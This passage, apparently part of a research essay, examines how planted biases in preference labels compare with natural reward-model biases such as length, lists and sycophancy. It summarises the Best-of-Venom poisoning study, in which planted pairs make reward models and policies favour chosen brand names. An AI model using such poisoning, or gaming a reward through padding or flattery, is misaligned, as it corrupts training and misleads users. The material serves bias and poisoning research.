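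The method moves some of the risk of bias from the labels to the scoring. If the language model scores longer answers as more thorough, a length bias can enter through an item that everyone considers desirable. In these experiments, the model being trained also scored the items and ranked the responses, so the same bias could affect both. One could measure how much of a length preference reaches the fitted reward by planting it in the rankings, then comparing the reward for short and long versions of equally thorough answers.

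## What can a planted bias say about the origin of a natural one?

A planted bias shows that labels can make a reward model favor a feature. It can't show that labels are the reason an existing reward model favors it. Three claims need separate evidence:

- Labels can produce a bias of this kind. Planting tests this.
- This particular reward model wouldn't have its bias if its labels didn't favor the feature. Removing the preference from the labels and retraining tests this.
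- The labels account for a given share of the bias, say 60%. Neither experiment establishes this alone.

Labels can shift a bias that arose without them, as with the value words that Llama and Gemma reward models rank differently. Christian and colleagues compared rankings early and late in training on the same pairs. The Gemma reward model came to score words like "choice" higher and "neighbors" and "volunteers" lower. The Llama reward model moved in the opposite direction, scoring "marriages" and "families" higher and "accuracy" lower. A planting experiment would therefore very likely succeed, even though the two language models already differed in the same direction before any training on preference labels.

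The share is harder to determine because it depends on what the experimenter replaces the labels with. Suppose a backbone starts with a weight of 1 on lists, the labels also favor lists with a strength of 1, and training moves the weight part of the way from the backbone's value to the labels' value. Also suppose that the responses are evenly matched, so balancing reduces the labels' strength to exactly zero.

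| What the experimenter changes | Final weight, training goes halfway | Final weight, training goes all the way |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Balances the wins and losses of lists | 0.5 | 0 |
| Deletes every pair with a list | 1 | 1 |
| Swaps in a backbone with no preference | 0.5 | 1 |

The labels appear to account for none of the bias when they are deleted, but for half or all of it when they are balanced, depending on how long training lasts. Balanced labels provide evidence that raters don't care about lists, while deletion leaves no evidence either way. Any estimate of the labels' share therefore needs to specify what, if anything, replaced them.

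Comparisons across many reward models don't settle how much of a bias comes from the backbone either. Christian and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which the choice of backbone explained over a quarter of the variance in how differently ten public reward models ranked words. If all ten had inherited the same bias toward a word entirely from their backbones, that bias would add nothing to this figure.

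### Features that carry some of the quality

Most natural features are related to quality, unlike a random marker. Joshi, Pan and He (2022) studied this difference in text classifiers in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* They call a feature necessary if changing it would probably change the correct label, and sufficient if adding it would probably produce that label. A director's name in a film review is neither. The word "not" is necessary in many sentences but not sufficient, because the meaning also depends on the other words.

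Their task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or is neutral. They planted "!!" as an irrelevant feature in 25% of examples and gave 90% of those the neutral label. They used negation and word overlap, which already occur in the data, as necessary features. Balancing the data and erasing the feature from the model's internal representation both work for irrelevant features. For necessary features, balancing doesn't make the model perform equally well with and without the feature, and erasing the feature does significant damage.

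Necessary features are also harder to test. To change the correct answer while keeping the word overlap high, an experimenter has to change something else in the sentence, and the model may fail because of that change rather than the overlap. On high-overlap sentence pairs where the second sentence didn't follow from the first, the same model scored 94% on one test set and 56% on another that needed more grammatical knowledge.

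Length behaves partly like "not" and partly like "!!". Removing a step from a recipe makes it worse as well as shorter, but padding only makes it longer. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tries to separate the two by splitting a response's appeal into information, which tends to grow with length, and desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency that don't depend on length. GPT-4 wrote answers to 805 instructions and also judged them. Pasting an answer three times in a row tripled its length without adding information, and the tripled answer won less than half the time. A planted rule that the longer response wins would have picked the tripled answer every time.

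They also asked GPT-4 for answers in five length bands and compared them with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words:

| Average length | Win rate against ordinary answers |
|---|---|
| 146 words | 20.7% |
| 355 words | 47.3% |
| 541 words | 62.6% |
| 708 words | 71.2% |
| 913 words | 67.0% |

The drop at the end suggests that GPT-4 doesn't simply reward each extra word. The copying test doesn't isolate the effect of length, because repetition makes an answer worse as well as longer. It shows that length alone isn't enough to win, but length could still slightly improve an answer's chances.

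Hu and colleagues attribute the length bias of reward models to human labels. In 14 public preference datasets, chosen responses were generally longer than rejected ones, and ten public reward models gave detailed answers an average score of 4.1, ordinary ones 3.2 and concise ones 1.2. But detailed answers also contain more information, and the team didn't retrain any reward model on altered labels, so their evidence for this origin is correlational.

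When a natural feature is linked to answer quality, a bias toward it is harder to remove without harm than a bias toward a random marker. The link also gives the bias another possible source, since a reward model can pick up a feature because it comes with good answers, as in *Alignment Tampering*. Experiments with a random marker will therefore tend to underestimate how much weight a natural feature can gain from the same rater preference.

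### One feature or a bundle

Even deliberate planting can introduce more than one feature. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) planted a preference for replies that mention a chosen name, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, in a positive or negative light. They used the language model PaLM 2 to rewrite good replies to include the name. They added 2,000 planted pairs to about 44,000 from HH-RLHF, and 3,500 to about 349,000 from SHP, a dataset based on Reddit votes. They then measured how often the reward model preferred a planted reply to the good reply it came from, averaged over six names and over positive and negative mentions.

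| How the winner is chosen | HH-RLHF: planted reply wins | SHP: planted reply wins |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model without planted pairs | 22.2% | 64.7% |
| Reward model with planted pairs | 87.8% | 89.8% |
| Same model, with a similar name swapped in | 63.8% | 75.4% |
| Always pick the longer reply | 76.8% | 56.8% |

The last row is the researchers' check on length. HH-RLHF replies are short, so adding a name usually made them longer, even though they had discarded any rewrite more than 1.5 times the original length. In held-out pairs like the planted ones, the planted reply was longer than the rejected reply 73% of the time, compared with 59% for ordinary chosen replies. So they had also planted some preference for longer replies on HH-RLHF, but not on SHP, where both figures were about 62%.

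Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude that length explains little of the effect, since the reward model picks the planted reply more often than the length rule does. That comparison shows only that length isn't the whole explanation. A model that rewarded both the name and length could easily reach 87.8%.

Their name swap is more informative. When they replaced Coca Cola with Pepsi or Shell with BP, for example, the planted replies won less often, so the reward model had learned something about the particular names. But the replies still won much more often than under the model without planted pairs. About 63% of the rise in win rate remained after the swap on HH-RLHF, and about 43% on SHP. (These figures are rough because the researchers didn't score the swapped replies with the unplanted model.) Part of what the model learned from the labels must therefore concern something else, such as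 length, PaLM 2's style or brand names in general. The result also varied by name. Replacing "refugees" with "migrants" in positive replies lowered their win rate only from 95.4% to 91.4%.

Natural features occur together in larger groups than planted ones. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that many correction methods target a single misleading feature, while real datasets often contain several.

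When raters favor several features that usually occur together, balancing the labels for only one of them makes the labels look less important than they are. Suppose raters like answers that look organized, which usually have lists, headings and bold text. If an experimenter balances only the lists, the new reward model will still score answers with lists highly, because those answers also have headings. The bias toward lists will seem not to depend on the labels, even though the labels still support it through the headings. Planting a single isolated marker avoids this problem because the marker doesn't occur together with other features that raters favor.

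### Raters who disagree

A planted rule applies the same preference every time, whereas raters differ from one another and from themselves on another day. Suppose half the raters give lists a weight of 2 and half ignore them. Between equally good answers, the one with the list wins 69% of the time. An experimenter could match that by adding a marker after labeling at a direction rate of 69%, but the match breaks down when quality differs:

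| Quality of the favored response, relative to the other | Boost from a list, mixed raters | Boost from a planted marker |
|---|---|---|
| Worse by 2 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Equal | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Better by 2 | 0.61 | 0.80 |

Measured in log-odds, the disagreement helps bad answers with lists more than good answers with lists. A marker planted at the same overall rate would therefore let a worse answer win less often than the natural preference does.

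Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, compared people with a pool of 13 simulated raters, made from three OpenAI models with different prompts. People preferred the longer output 62% of the time, and the simulated raters 64%. For outputs with lists, the figures were 69% and 63%, so the simulated preference was about a third weaker in log-odds. These rates don't control for quality, so similar rates could hide different preferences. The pool also includes one rater instructed to prefer long answers and one instructed to prefer short ones, so its average partly reflects the researchers' choices.

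A single GPT-4 rater agreed with the human majority 65% of the time, almost as often as another person did (66%), but it was much more consistent. Its label differed from the majority of three others 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people.

That consistency changed the outcome of training. With human labels, optimizing a policy harder against the reward model improved its answers for a while and then made them worse. With labels from the single GPT-4 rater, the answers never got worse. They did when Dubois and colleagues used the whole pool of raters and replaced half the labels with coin flips, which reverses a quarter of all labels. In separate tests, they found that the coin flips were mostly responsible for the decline, and that 25% was the lowest reversal rate they tried that produced one.

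So an experiment with one consistent rater may make a reward model look safer to optimize than it would be with human labels. The experiment didn't measure whether the noise strengthened any particular bias. Wu's random swaps raised the correlation between length and reward, which suggests that it could.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also point out that raters who work for the same vendor under the same conditions may shift in the same direction, and more labels from the same workforce wouldn't cancel that shift. In their example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. If each rater gives one label on an evenly matched comparison, the standard error of the win rate is then about 7 percentage points instead of 1.6. Planting experiments usually draw each label independently, so they overstate how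 precisely anyone can measure a natural preference.

Nearly all of this is a proposal, though it is documented that content moderators and safety labelers have often worked under psychological strain, with repeated exposure to disturbing material and little support. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data from people who rank chatbot responses, and the group sizes, correlations and shifts in their calculations are illustrative. The most direct of their five predictions is that the more distressing content raters have seen, the more they like unconditional emotional validation. Testing this requires private records from labeling companies.

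Their planned pilot wouldn't test the cause either. It would sample five answers to each of 200 prompts from three training stages of an open model, Tulu 3 8B, and check whether their measures of emotional style are reliable. They say showing a causal effect would require data on individual raters or a controlled experiment, such as comparing labels under neutral and stressful conditions, which would need ethical review.

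### Preferences that depend on the prompt

Most planted preferences apply to every prompt. Baumgärtner and colleagues built their pairs from randomly chosen prompts, and the trained policies used the names even where they were irrelevant. For positive mentions, after three rounds of training on the highest-scoring answers, the top answer named the target on at least 95% of test prompts for all six names on HH-RLHF and four of the six on SHP.

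Raters usually want a feature only in some kinds of responses. For example, they may like lists in instructions but dislike them in condolences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect the effect of stress to appear mainly on prompts about distress or loneliness.

Suppose a planted bias adds 0.85 to the reward for lists on every prompt in one reward model, while a natural bias in another adds 1.7 on half the prompts and nothing on the rest, so the average is the same. If a policy starts with lists in 20% of its answers to every prompt and trains at a strength of 3, the planted bias raises that to 76%. The natural bias raises it to 98% on half the prompts and leaves it at 20% on the others, for an overall rate of 59%. The planted bias therefore overstates how widely the natural one spreads and understates its effect on the prompts where it applies.

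An uneven preference is also easy to miss in the labels. If stress affects a fifth of labels on distress prompts and shifts the win rate among those labels by 15 percentage points, the win rate across all distress prompts moves by 3 points. If distress prompts make up 5% of the dataset, the overall rate moves by 0.15 points, too little for most analyses to detect.

### What the backbone already prefers

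Experimenters choose markers for which the backbone has little existing preference, so the labels have almost all the influence. With natural features, the backbone already has preferences. Christian and colleagues compared every pairing of Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters with Gemma 2 models from 2 to 27 billion. In all 21 pairings, the Llama model leaned relatively more toward "Freedom" and the Gemma model toward "Love", and the gap mostly grew with model size. A planting experiment on a small backbone may therefore overstate how much labels influence the biases of a large one.

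*Best-of-Venom* hints at how an existing preference changes the result of planting. On HH-RLHF, the unplanted reward model preferred replies with positive mentions 30.5% of the time and replies with negative ones 13.9% of the time. Planting the same number of pairs for each raised these rates to 95.2% and 80.4%, so the rate for negative mentions remained lower. However, the initial difference could come from the original labels, and the pattern didn't hold on SHP, where the rate for negative mentions was slightly higher before planting but slightly lower afterward.

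### What planting does well

Despite these differences, planting a bias has an advantage over studying a natural one, because the experimenter knows what the labels would be without it. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) tests sycophancy with questions in which the user tentatively suggests a wrong answer. The experiment varied how well agreement with the user predicted the preferred response, and each reward model could then be compared with one trained on the same data without the planted sycophancy. Nobody can train such a reference model for natural sycophancy, because the unbiased labels are unknown.

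Planting is also cheap to repeat. Dubois and colleagues paid about $6 for 1,000 simulated training labels, roughly a fiftieth of the cost of human ones, so an experimenter can afford to test several direction rates, backbones and seeds. Simulations can also reproduce overall results even when they get some details wrong. Across eleven models, the ranking in simulation had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from human feedback and human evaluation, despite the mismatch on lists.

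Planting a bias isolates one cause. If a reward model amplifies a random marker, correlation with quality can't be the reason. If it reproduces the marker's bias at the planted strength but seems to amplify a bias toward lists, the experimenter has narrowed the search to the ways lists differ from the marker.

### Planting a replica

A better test would plant a copy of a natural bias next to the original. Lists are a good candidate because a language model can add or remove them without changing much else. The experiment could run as follows:

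1. Measure the natural preference. Ask the original raters, or people recruited the same way, to judge minimal pairs with and without a list, for several kinds of prompt. Suppose they choose the list 80% of the time on how-to questions and 60% on other questions, which are equally common. The strengths are 1.39 and 0.41, with an average of 0.90.
2. Neutralise it. Take the training pairs in which exactly one response has a list and the other could reasonably have one. Remove the list, then add one to either response at random.
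3. Plant the replica. Do the same, but give the list to the chosen response 80% of the time on how-to questions and 60% of the time on the rest.
4. Plant a marker in the same pairs at the same rates, with the lists still neutralised.
5. Train reward models on all four versions of the data, including the original, with several backbones and several seeds. Measure the mean reward gap on minimal pairs for lists and for the marker.

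The rewriting model should also process the original version, removing each list and putting it back, so that its habits don't differ between versions.

| Comparison | What a difference would mean |
|---|---|
| Original and neutralised | The labels' preference for lists contributed to the bias |
| Original and list replica | The labels taught something that the measured strength and spread don't capture |
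| List replica and marker replica | Lists are easier or harder to learn than the marker, or the backbone already has a view of one of them |
| The same data on different backbones | The backbone affects how a preference in the labels turns into reward |

Suppose the reward gap for lists is 1.20 with the original labels, 0.20 with neutralised ones and 1.10 with the replica. Replacing the natural preference with indifference removes 1.00 of the gap, and the replica restores 0.90, which matches its planted strength. The remaining 0.10 might come from headings that accompany natural lists, disagreement among raters or measurement error. The experimenter could then say what share of the bias the labels account for, given this backbone and this way of neutralising.

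Length would be much harder to replicate, because a program can't move 100 words of useful content from one response to another. Padding a response would add length without changing its information, but Hu and colleagues' pasted answers show that it can easily make the response worse in other ways.

No published study seems to have carried out the whole design. Bharadwaj and colleagues came closest to the measuring step, but they didn't plant a replica. Christian and colleagues held the labels fixed across backbones but planted nothing. Zhang and colleagues both removed and planted preferences for bold text and lists in the same dataset. Their win rate for bold text was 89% with the natural labels and 88% with 500 planted pairs in their place. These similar rates don't establish a successful replica, because the planted pairs were one-sided and so had no finite strength to match to the natural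 preference.
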